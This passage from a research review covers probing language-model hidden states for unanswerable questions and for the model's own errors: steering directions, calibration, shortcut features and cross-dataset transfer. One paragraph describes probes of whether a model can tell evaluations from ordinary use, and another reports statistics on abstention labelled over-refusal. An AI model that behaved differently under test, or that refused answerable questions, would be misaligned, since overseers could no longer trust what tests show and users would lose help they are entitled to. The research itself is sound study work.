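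They computed a direction at every layer, for each of the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. To choose one, they added each direction to the hidden states and measured how strongly it pushed the model towards abstaining. The prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, and for both models that word begins with the token "un". If *p* is the probability of "un" as the first token, a direction's score is the average over questions of

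log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A direction that raised *p* from 1% to 50% on a question would raise the log-odds of *p* from −4.6 to 0. In Llama 3, the selected direction always came from layer 16 of 32, at the last token before the reply. In Gemma 3, it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48.

To classify a new question, the researchers used the direction as a probe's weights and labeled the question unanswerable if the weighted sum of its hidden state's values passed a cutoff.

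A direction chosen for its effect on behavior may not be the best one for detecting a concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions in three models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept was never the one that best steered the model, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means. The best directions for detecting and steering were less clearly separate for the concept "unknown".

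Lavi and colleagues compared their directions with logistic-regression classifiers trained on the same models' hidden states. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. The columns for other datasets show the average score across all twelve ways of taking a direction or classifier from one dataset and testing it on another.

| Method | Llama 3, same dataset | Llama 3, other datasets | Gemma 3, same dataset | Gemma 3, other datasets |
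| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained classifier | 86.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 68.6 |
| Direction, original cutoff | 83.7 | 69.0 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Direction, new cutoff | 83.7 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 79.2 |

The classifier does slightly better than the direction on its own dataset and much worse on others. The direction also does much worse on new data, but a new cutoff recovers nearly all of the loss. For example, at its original cutoff, Llama 3's SQuAD direction flagged 98% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions but also 84% of the answerable ones. With a new cutoff, it classified about 77% of each group correctly, because it still ranked the questions well.

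The comparison favors the direction, though, because the direction's cutoff was reset using labeled questions from the new dataset, while the classifier kept its old one. When neither cutoff is adjusted, the direction leads by only 3 to 4 points on other datasets. Some of the classifier's loss might also come from a misplaced cutoff.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B. Moving a direction between datasets lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, while two trained alternatives lost 16 and 22. Again, only the direction got a new cutoff, this time the median score on the new dataset. Finding the median requires no labels, but it works as a cutoff because exactly half of the test questions were unanswerable, which a developer couldn't count on in practice.

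### Is it answerability, or the coming reply?

Lavi and colleagues chose directions that make the model write "un", and every prompt they used contained the word "unanswerable". The directions might therefore only show what the model is about to write.

The RepLiQA results count against this. Under that prompt, Llama 3 declined 42% of the unanswerable questions, but the direction flagged 96% of them and wrongly flagged only 3% of the answerable ones. If the direction had only tracked the coming reply, it would have missed most of the unanswerable questions that the model answered.

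Steering along the same direction can also make the models more or less likely to abstain. The researchers added the direction at various strengths and averaged the results over both models and all four datasets. At the highest strength, the models declined 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones. When the researchers subtracted it instead, the models declined 19% and 2%. Steering this strong overrides the difference between the two kinds of question, so the result is weak evidence about how the models normally decide.

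Some of the direction's apparent mistakes were labeling errors in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions and judged that 26 had the wrong label. One question asked where the ileum is and was labeled "unanswerable", although the passage called the ileum the final part of the small intestine. Another 53 were clear failures of the direction.

The signal also appears outside reading tests. With new cutoffs, the four directions reached F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware, a dataset of questions without passages. Many of these questions are unanswerable because they are subjective or philosophical. Du and Hu report a comparable direction for impossible math and coding problems.

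### Abstention that didn't track answerability

*Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, compares the signal with behavior on SelfAware, a dataset of 3,369 questions. The answerable questions come from trivia and general-knowledge datasets, and the unanswerable ones include "Did we invent math or discover it?"

In the study, a probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B separated the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each kind, so guessing gives 50%. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, then classified each of Llama's responses as an answer or an abstention.

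| Questions | Answered | Abstained | Share abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |

The model abstained slightly more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Unanswerable questions made up 28% of those it declined and 31% of the dataset, so declining at random would have worked about as well.

The signal was stronger, on average, for the unanswerable questions that the model answered than for those it declined, so a weak signal does not explain why it answered them. On a scale where answerable questions averaged about +1.5, the unanswerable ones averaged −1.82 when the model answered and −1.47 when it declined. Slobodkin and colleagues instead found that the unanswerable questions that the model answered fell between the answerable questions and the declined ones. The results may differ because Slobodkin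 and colleagues used the last layer, which is more likely to reflect the reply the model is about to give.

The weakest part of the study is the judge. The researchers checked 15 of its verdicts and agreed with them all, but 15 agreements are compatible with an error rate as high as 18%. Errors on that scale wouldn't close the gap between 97% and 24%, but they could create or hide a difference between 24% and 27%. It's also unclear what counts as abstaining on some of these questions. For example, setting out both views on whether people invented mathematics would be a good response, but the judge might count it as an answer.

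The study covers only one model, Llama. Wagner measured AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, so the signal isn't unique to Llama. But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.87, so the wording may account for much of the probe's success. The behavioral result hasn't been replicated across models in this way. The Llama study also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the signal at all.

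Some abstentions on answerable questions, which the study calls "over-refusal", may have been justified, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. In Wagner's sample of 150 answerable SelfAware questions, Llama 3.1 8B got only 42% right. If it tends to decline trivia that it would otherwise get wrong, many of its 641 abstentions were good decisions. Its abstentions may have followed a signal of likely error, even though they didn't follow answerability.

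## Hidden states that predict the model's own errors

Researchers looking for an error signal need new labels for every model, because the only way to find out whether a model such as Llama 3.1 8B will get a trivia question right is to run it. By contrast, anyone can check whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question without running a model. To get the error labels, researchers ask the model each question and grade its answers. They then train a probe to predict the grades from the model's hidden states.

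These labels differ even between similar models. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that two models could both answer, changed the prompt, and recorded which ones each model then got wrong. Both models missed only 9% to 16% of the questions that either missed.

Luck affects the labels too. If a model has to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it will be right about three quarters of the time without knowing what a composite number is.

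### Before, during and after the answer

An error signal can appear before, during, or after the model's answer. A signal before the answer is the most useful for seeking help, because the model could ask or search first. But it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because the hidden state at that point is the same for both.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict, from a trivia question alone, their chance of answering it correctly. The training data came from 30 sampled answers to each question. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho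 Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised that to 78%, although the training had used only bare questions. Unlike fitting a probe to a frozen model, this training changed the whole model, so it may have created part of the signal.

To measure the signal after the answer, researchers showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was true. Without examples in the prompt, the probability the model gave to "true" was usually near 50%. Adding examples made this probability better calibrated.

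Accuracy is a poor measure of such self-judgments. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The 32-billion-parameter version judged whether its own answers were correct with 80% to 84% accuracy on material from its training data and 53% to 55% accuracy on later events. It had answered 80% to 83% of the first group correctly and 44% of the second, so it would have scored about as well by approving every answer in the first group and rejecting every answer in the second.

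Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes detect a model's errors better when they read the hidden state at the answer itself. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", their probe reads the hidden state at "Hartford", while earlier probes would usually read the last token of the question or of the reply. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors. Its last column uses no probe, only the model's score for the least likely token in its answer.

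| Model and questions | End of question | Answer itself | End of reply | Token score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Reading the answer helps most in math, where the model hasn't worked anything out by the end of the question. For Llama, the token score does nearly as well as the probe, so much of the error signal is visible in the model's output probabilities.

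The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions. In one of these groups, the model usually gave the same wrong answer, but the probe could pick out the right answers that the model occasionally gave.

Some kinds of error are much easier to recognize than others. Probes trained to recognize questions that drew more than ten different answers had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model repeated one wrong answer at least half the time.

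### Hard for everyone, or hard for this model?

A probe could predict errors just by recognizing hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. Model A's average confidence was 0.46 on questions that only A got right and 0.41 on questions that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.41 and 0.48. Each model's confidence therefore contained some information about its own knowledge, but the differences were only 5 and 7 percentage points.

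*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a hidden state as a mix of "public" information, which any model could get from the question, and "private" information, such as whether this model recalled the fact. To separate them, a researcher can train a probe on one model's hidden states to predict another model's errors. If this probe does as well as one trained on the second model's own hidden states, the probes give no evidence of privileged access, meaning knowledge of a model's own state that an outside observer couldn't have.

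The question text alone predicts a model's errors better in some subjects than in others. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier that saw only the question text reached an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. Some reasoning problems look hard, but it is difficult to tell from the wording of a medical question whether a particular model knows the fact.

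Simple measurements can predict a model's errors better than a probe of its hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models on writing conclusions from sets of premises. On new kinds of data, a baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every probe applied before the model answered. Ten visible features of the finished answer, such as its length and completeness, also beat the probes once careful judges had graded the answers. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text.

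For this reason, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) subtracted the linear effect of prompt length from each number in the hidden state before training a probe. Comparing answers to the same question is a stronger control because it holds difficulty fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison early in the models' reasoning. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the hidden states added little across questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

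### Forecasts with better-sized confidence

Forecasting is a good test of error signals because every forecast comes with a stated probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that reads news articles, predicts an event and gives a probability that its prediction is right. Its average confidence was about 50%, but only about 37% of its forecasts were right.

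On 3,020 test forecasts, a probe trained on hidden states from the model's reasoning ranked correct forecasts above incorrect ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758 respectively. The probe was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for stated confidence. For example, forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were correct only 70% of the time.

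So for this model, the hidden states didn't improve the ranking of forecasts. The better calibration may not come from privileged access either, because the probe's training data showed how often the model was right. Adjusting the stated confidence with the same data might have made it equally well calibrated. In a separate math experiment on a model trained for calibrated confidence, the researchers made this adjustment, and the stated confidence was then slightly better calibrated than the probe.

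The evidence from GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special forecasting training, is stronger. A probe on its hidden states ranked forecasts better than the model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.69. The advantage remained when the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had mentioned a probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage after a similar check was small enough to be due to chance.

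Much of the signal is present before the model starts reasoning. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B's hidden states at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Part of this signal could reflect whether the articles mentioned the correct answer, because the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

A 32-billion-parameter version, forced to answer without reasoning, gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. The researchers measured how widely it spread its probability over possible answers at that point. On the third of questions with the least spread, its accuracy after reasoning was 56%. On the third with the most spread, reasoning raised accuracy only from 9% to 13%. The researchers suggest searching for more articles in those cases but didn't test this.

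### Detecting a planted error without predicting failure

A model can have a clear internal signal that its context contains an error but no comparable signal that its own answer will be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested this with 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. Each problem was a conversation that already contained the model's supposed replies to the earlier steps. The researchers also made 900 altered copies, for a total of 1,400 traces, by replacing one of those replies with a wrong one and recalculating the later steps from it. The planted errors included adding one to a result, multiplying it by ten and using the wrong operation.

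The experiments covered four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Linear probes separated altered from clean traces with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997. Probes trained on four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case, so they were not relying only on features specific to each kind.

The same probe's score was about as good as guessing at predicting which planted errors would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

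Both results can hold. Suppose an earlier reply says that three boxes of four pens contain 13 pens, and the next step asks for half of them. A model that uses the 13 will answer 6.5, and one that recalculates will answer 6. The mistake is in the context both times, so a probe that detects it should give a high score both times, and that score wouldn't show whether the model will get the next step wrong.

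The researchers reused the probe that detected planted errors and never trained one to predict failure, so the experiment doesn't show that the hidden states lack an error signal. There were also few failures to predict, because the measure counts only problems that the model solves when the context is clean, and without extended reasoning the models solved 23% to 31% of problems in that condition.

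The models' words were even less informative. Without extended reasoning, no model expressed doubt in any of its 258 replies. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave scores at the two ends of the scale. The paper calls the error rates at the two ends indistinguishable but gives no figures.

The researchers also tried three ways of acting on the probe's warnings. They told the model to recheck its work, regenerated the previous step, or sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest probe score ("branch-and-pick"). The table shows how many wrong answers became right ("rescued") and how many right answers became wrong ("broken"). The Qwen results come from 65 traces.

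| Model and intervention | Rescued | Broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B, recheck instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, regenerate previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, branch-and-pick | 4 | 0 |

Goel and colleagues favor branch-and-pick because it breaks few right answers, although regenerating the step had a larger net gain for Qwen (5 versus 3). Gains this small could be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, the recheck instruction and regeneration each break about as many answers as they fix, but the instruction changed no outcomes for Qwen.

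Regenerating the previous step cut the share of traces that set off the probe from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't rise to match. The models failed most of the clean problems too, so many of their wrong answers had causes that removing the planted error couldn't fix.

### Errors that look like correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives a reason some errors may be hard to detect, even with a probe trained to detect them. A model that has never encountered Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland. A model might also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has often seen "Obama" and "Chicago" together. The same association produces a correct answer about where he studied, so the hidden states may look much alike for the wrong answer about his birthplace and the right one about his studies.

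To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt. They called an error "associated" if this changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. For Llama 3 8B, they counted 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. The probability of the answer did worse, at 0.86 and 0.49, so for associated errors it was no better than guessing. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

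Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, compared with 1% for the least popular. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often, so these errors may matter more in practice than their share of the dataset suggests.

Refusal training had the same problem. The researchers trained Llama to refuse questions where it made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

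This result is partly due to how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend heavily on the subject's name, as correct recall does, so some internal similarity is to be expected. But Orgad and colleagues sorted errors only by how often the model repeated them, and they too found that persistent errors were hard to recognize. An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance, though a cutoff that catches most associated errors would also flag many correct answers.

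### Confident errors on facts the model knows

Models sometimes make confident errors about facts they can recall correctly. Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions with different prompts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it said Arctic fox after an instruction to "create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

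Across three models, two datasets and four styles of prompt, the models got about 4% to 14% of known facts wrong. To check that the right answers were still available, the researchers steered the models towards the hidden states of correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on facts the models had never got right.

In further tests with realistic prompts, the models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of their errors on facts they knew. One measure of certainty was the probability of the answer's first token, and the researchers set the cutoff for high certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. These confident errors recurred across different prompts more often than random samples of the models' errors did, so they weren't just noise.

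Methods that abstain when the model seems uncertain caught relatively few of these errors. Linear probes caught more, and adding extra examples of confident errors to their training data helped further. The comparison favors probes because the researchers had selected errors that the model made with high certainty. Still, it shows that a hidden state can contain signs of an error even when the model's output probabilities suggest confidence.

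The two studies sort errors differently, so this result need not contradict the finding that associated errors look like correct recall. A model that gives Obama's birthplace as "Chicago" may or may not be able to recall the right answer, whereas errors on known facts occur only on questions the model has already answered correctly. Rephrasing those questions may be better than having the model abstain.

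## What probes really read, and whether it carries over to new data

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has detected something in the hidden states that correlates with the labels in its dataset. The claim that the model knows a question has no answer is stronger, because the probe might instead be detecting the question's topic, length, difficulty or source, any of which can predict the label in a particular dataset. Researchers can test the stronger claim by checking whether the probe still works on data where these features don't predict the label.

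### Shortcuts in the training data

RAGTruth is a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked made-up content. It covers answering questions, writing summaries and turning structured data into text. Llama 2 7B makes things up most often in data-to-text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule flagging every data-to-text answer and no others had an AUROC of 0.71, while published detectors that use the model's internals scored 0.70 to 0.75.

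The table compares a linear probe with one of those detectors, ReDeEP, which tracks how much the model draws on the supplied text and how much on its own memory.

| Task | Answers with made-up content | ReDeEP, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Data to text | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Summaries | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

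Both methods do better on the combined data than on any single task. Many comparisons in the combined data pair a data-to-text answer with an answer from another task, and a detector can get most of those right just by recognizing the task. This is easy because data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a data format. A linear probe trained to detect JSON prompts had an AUROC of 1.0.

Probes can also use a question's topic as a shortcut for predicting errors. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3 8B gets nearly all the questions right in some subject areas and nearly all wrong in others. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well such shortcuts predict Llama's errors. They gave only the question to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to know many facts, and trained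 a classifier on its output. Across six datasets, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

They then split ParaRel so that no subject area appeared in both the training and the test questions.

| Method | Familiar subjects | New subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question text only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Llama's confidence in a one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 |

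The probe, here a small neural network, did much worse on new subjects, but its lead over the text-only classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13. So it probably reads something about Llama as well as about the question. But a much simpler measure, Llama's confidence when told to answer in one word, did slightly better than the probe on new subjects.

The risk is greatest when the two classes come from different sources, as in SelfAware, where a probe can succeed by distinguishing quiz questions from philosophical ones. The Reddit questions that Wagner used, from the CREPE dataset, avoid this problem because the sound questions and those with false assumptions come from the same forum. A classifier given only the words scored 0.59 on CREPE, down from 0.87 on SelfAware. The probes also did worse on CREPE, but false assumptions may be harder to recognize than philosophical questions, so the shortcut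 may not explain their whole drop.

Wagner also checked whether the SelfAware probe was detecting difficulty. If it was, answerable questions that the model got wrong should look like unanswerable ones. Wagner trained a probe without those questions, then tested it on them. It still separated them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't detecting difficulty, but it doesn't rule out that the probe was detecting a question's source, because the answerable questions come from the same trivia datasets whether the model gets them right or wrong.

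A probe can measure the wrong thing if it is built from the wrong comparison. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed two difference-in-means directions from 50 science exam questions. One went from the question with no answer to the question with its correct answer, and the other went from wrong answers to correct ones. The first was more consistent across questions, but it mostly recorded that an answer was present, whether right or wrong. Using it to pick answers for Gemma 2 2B gave 27.6% accuracy, close to guessing among four options, compared with 66.5% for the second.

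### Removing the shortcuts

Matched pairs are the most direct remedy. Du and Hu built 800 of them, each with an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same paragraph. They shortened long paragraphs to 150 words and checked that the answer was still there. Searching for the answer's words wasn't enough, because a name or date can appear elsewhere in the paragraph without answering the question. They took no more than three pairs from any Wikipedia article, so that no single subject dominated.

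How researchers make the unanswerable half of a pair also matters. The easiest way is to delete the passage, but a probe can then succeed by detecting that the passage is missing, which won't help when a passage is present but lacks the answer. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares probes trained on questions whose passages were deleted with probes trained on questions that keep their original, unhelpful passages. As its title indicates, the choice still makes a difference after calibration.

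Splitting matched pairs between training and test data can make a probe's accuracy misleading. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe meant to detect when a passage contradicts what the model remembers. A random split put one half of some pairs in the training data and the other half in the test data. The probe then tended to give each test item the label of its near-copy, which was always wrong, so its accuracy was only 24%, far below chance. Keeping pairs together raised accuracy at the same layer to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. A researcher who used the random split to choose a layer could easily have picked the wrong one.

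When exact pairs aren't available, researchers can balance the suspected shortcut across both classes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes that are supposed to show whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Tests usually look like exam questions and ordinary requests look casual, so a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy from the format alone. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that tests and ordinary requests each appeared in both formats, then trained on all four combinations so that format no longer predicted the label.

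Holding out whole categories, as Seo and colleagues did with subject areas, requires no rewriting, but it catches only the shortcuts that researchers think to hold out. After Seo and colleagues removed the known shortcuts, their text-only classifier still did better than guessing, so some shortcuts remained.

A control task measures how much a probe could achieve from a shortcut alone. Suppose a researcher chooses a label for each topic by coin toss and gives it to every question on that topic. A probe that predicts these labels for new questions on the same topics can only do so by recognizing the topics. If it scores nearly as well as the answerability probe, topic could explain the answerability result. Kamiński and colleagues instead shuffled the labels question by question. This is a weaker check because it breaks the link between topic and label, so it can't reveal a topic shortcut.

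Erasure and steering test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, but that information could still be a shortcut. For example, if a model tends to decline philosophical questions, erasing a direction for philosophy would make it decline fewer of them, and on SelfAware this would look just like erasing answerability. Interventions are therefore most convincing when the directions come from matched pairs.

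### Testing probes on new data

Some detectors perform near chance on new data. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained simple probes and published detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. Results were also near random when they trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth. The hidden states may still have contained an error signal on SQuAD. If the detectors had mostly learned to recognize RAGTruth's data-to-text task, that would have helped them little on SQuAD, which consists entirely of reading questions.

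In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect errors on seven datasets. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on one set of general factual questions worked fairly well on other such sets, but the biology and math probes didn't transfer in this way.

To see why, they measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For most pairs of datasets it was below 0.5. The two most similar probes, for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. Armstrong and colleagues found even lower similarities in two small models, below 0.15 between directions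 for science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these results. Qwen's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.05. A similarity of 0.3 can therefore indicate that two probes have something in common.

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A combination of the six separate directions also did worse. But when the training data included all seven datasets, one linear probe did nearly as well as the seven probes trained on one dataset each. A single direction can apparently work for many tasks if the training data includes them.

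Transfer also depends on which internal measurement a probe uses. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds under the same conditions, on seven datasets in three formats (short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice). The table shows how well three kinds of probe predicted Qwen3 8B's errors on datasets they weren't trained on, in the same format as the training data or a different one.

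| What the probe reads | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average hidden state | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Attention to the prompt versus the answer so far | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Variation between layers, plus output uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The last probe takes only three numbers as input. Two measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the third measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With so few inputs, the probe can learn little about any particular dataset, which may be why its performance drops so little on new data, although the ranking of the measurements was quite different with Gemma 3 12B. Larger probes, which can learn more about a dataset, generally transferred worse.

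The training data also affected how well probes worked. Probes usually did worse if the model had to write one sentence of reasoning before answering. They also did worse when the researchers graded the training answers by word overlap with a reference answer instead of having another language model grade them. On one set of science questions, the word-overlap grades agreed with a human's only 55% of the time, while the language model's grades agreed 94% of the time.

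Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven datasets and tested them on individual claims in longer texts about subjects such as books, cities and inventions. For Qwen3 8B, the probe that uses three numbers had an average AUROC of 0.68, and a probe on the last hidden state had 0.58. The model's output uncertainty, which is computed from its output probabilities and needs no training, also scored 0.68. For Gemma, the three-number probe scored 0.59, slightly below output uncertainty at 0.61. The probes worked somewhat on the new texts, but no better than output uncertainty.

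The best evidence that probes transfer to new data comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label which of these were made up. They trained linear probes on about 25,000 samples, including some short trivia answers. On long answers like those in training, the probes for two Llama models had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87. They scored 0.86 and 0.87 on medical questions, which weren't in the training data, and 0.85 and 0.86 on math problems, where there are usually no names or dates to invent.

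One likely reason for the better transfer is that a single long answer can contain both real and invented names, which then share a topic, prompt and author, much as in a matched pair. The math result is less certain because the researchers scored each solution by its single most suspicious token, which gave longer solutions more chances to get a high score. If the models also made more mistakes in longer solutions, length could explain part of the result. For the smaller Llama model, sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differed worked as well as the probe.

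Transfer was also uneven between long and short answers. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 below trivia-trained probes on short trivia answers. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below long-answer probes on long answers. This is inconvenient for researchers because short answers are much easier to label.

### When a strong association defeats the detector

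A detector can also fail on some questions within a dataset. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied errors that come from associations, such as the one between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces. To control the strength of the association, they invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They chose an attribute based on the person's surname with probability ρ, and at random otherwise. They then trained small language models on descriptions of some of these people and tested error detectors on questions about the others.

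Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but their AUROCs, including the linear probe's, fell sharply as ρ rose towards 0.9. The same thing happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

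Real training data has no ρ to adjust, so the researchers used Wikipedia to estimate how closely a question and the model's answer were associated:

association = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

They sorted questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into five groups by the strength of this association. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector got worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest associations. Models were also more confident in these answers and repeated them more consistently.

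This agrees with the earlier evidence that associated errors look much like correct recall. It also means that if most questions in a test set involve weak associations, a probe may score well on average and still miss the errors that sound most plausible. However, Wikipedia counts are only a rough guide to what a model has learned, and strongly associated questions may differ in other ways.

### One model's probe on another model's text

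If a probe reads a model's knowledge of its own state, it should do much worse on text by a different model. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models by training a probe on each model's own answers and then running it on answers by the other four. They used stronger probes here, which are trained together with small additions to the model's weights. The AUROCs on other models' text were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text.

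In these tests, the second model read the finished text, and the probe read the second model's hidden states. The probe had no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so anything it detected had to come from the text and the second model's knowledge of the subject.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter. Probes on larger models did better in every test condition, and even on answers written by smaller models they were more accurate than probes on the models that wrote them. The larger models also had more added trainable parameters, which may explain some of their advantage.

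Srey and colleagues found something similar with their three-number probe. On text generated by Qwen3 8B, the probe scored 0.68 using that model's own hidden states, 0.69 using those of the smaller Qwen3 4B, and 0.64 using those of Gemma 3 12B.

This result helps with checking the output of closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't see, but it is weak evidence about self-knowledge. The drop of 0.02 to 0.04 might reflect some privileged access, or just that each probe was trained on its own model's style. Either way, most of what these probes detect doesn't depend on which model wrote the text. They also work only once the model has written the name or date, so they can't show whether it had an internal signal of not knowing before it began to answer.

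### What a failed transfer shows

A probe that classifies examples from a new task poorly may only need a new cutoff, as Lavi and colleagues found with their answerability directions. If its AUROC also falls, a new cutoff won't be enough. Either the hidden states contain no usable signal on the new task, or they contain one along a different direction. Training a new probe on labeled examples from the new task can distinguish these possibilities, which the old probe can't do because it reads only one direction.

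In experiments by Azizian and colleagues, new probes trained on the task itself did much better, detecting errors that probes from other tasks missed. So the signal was there, but the old probes were reading the wrong direction.

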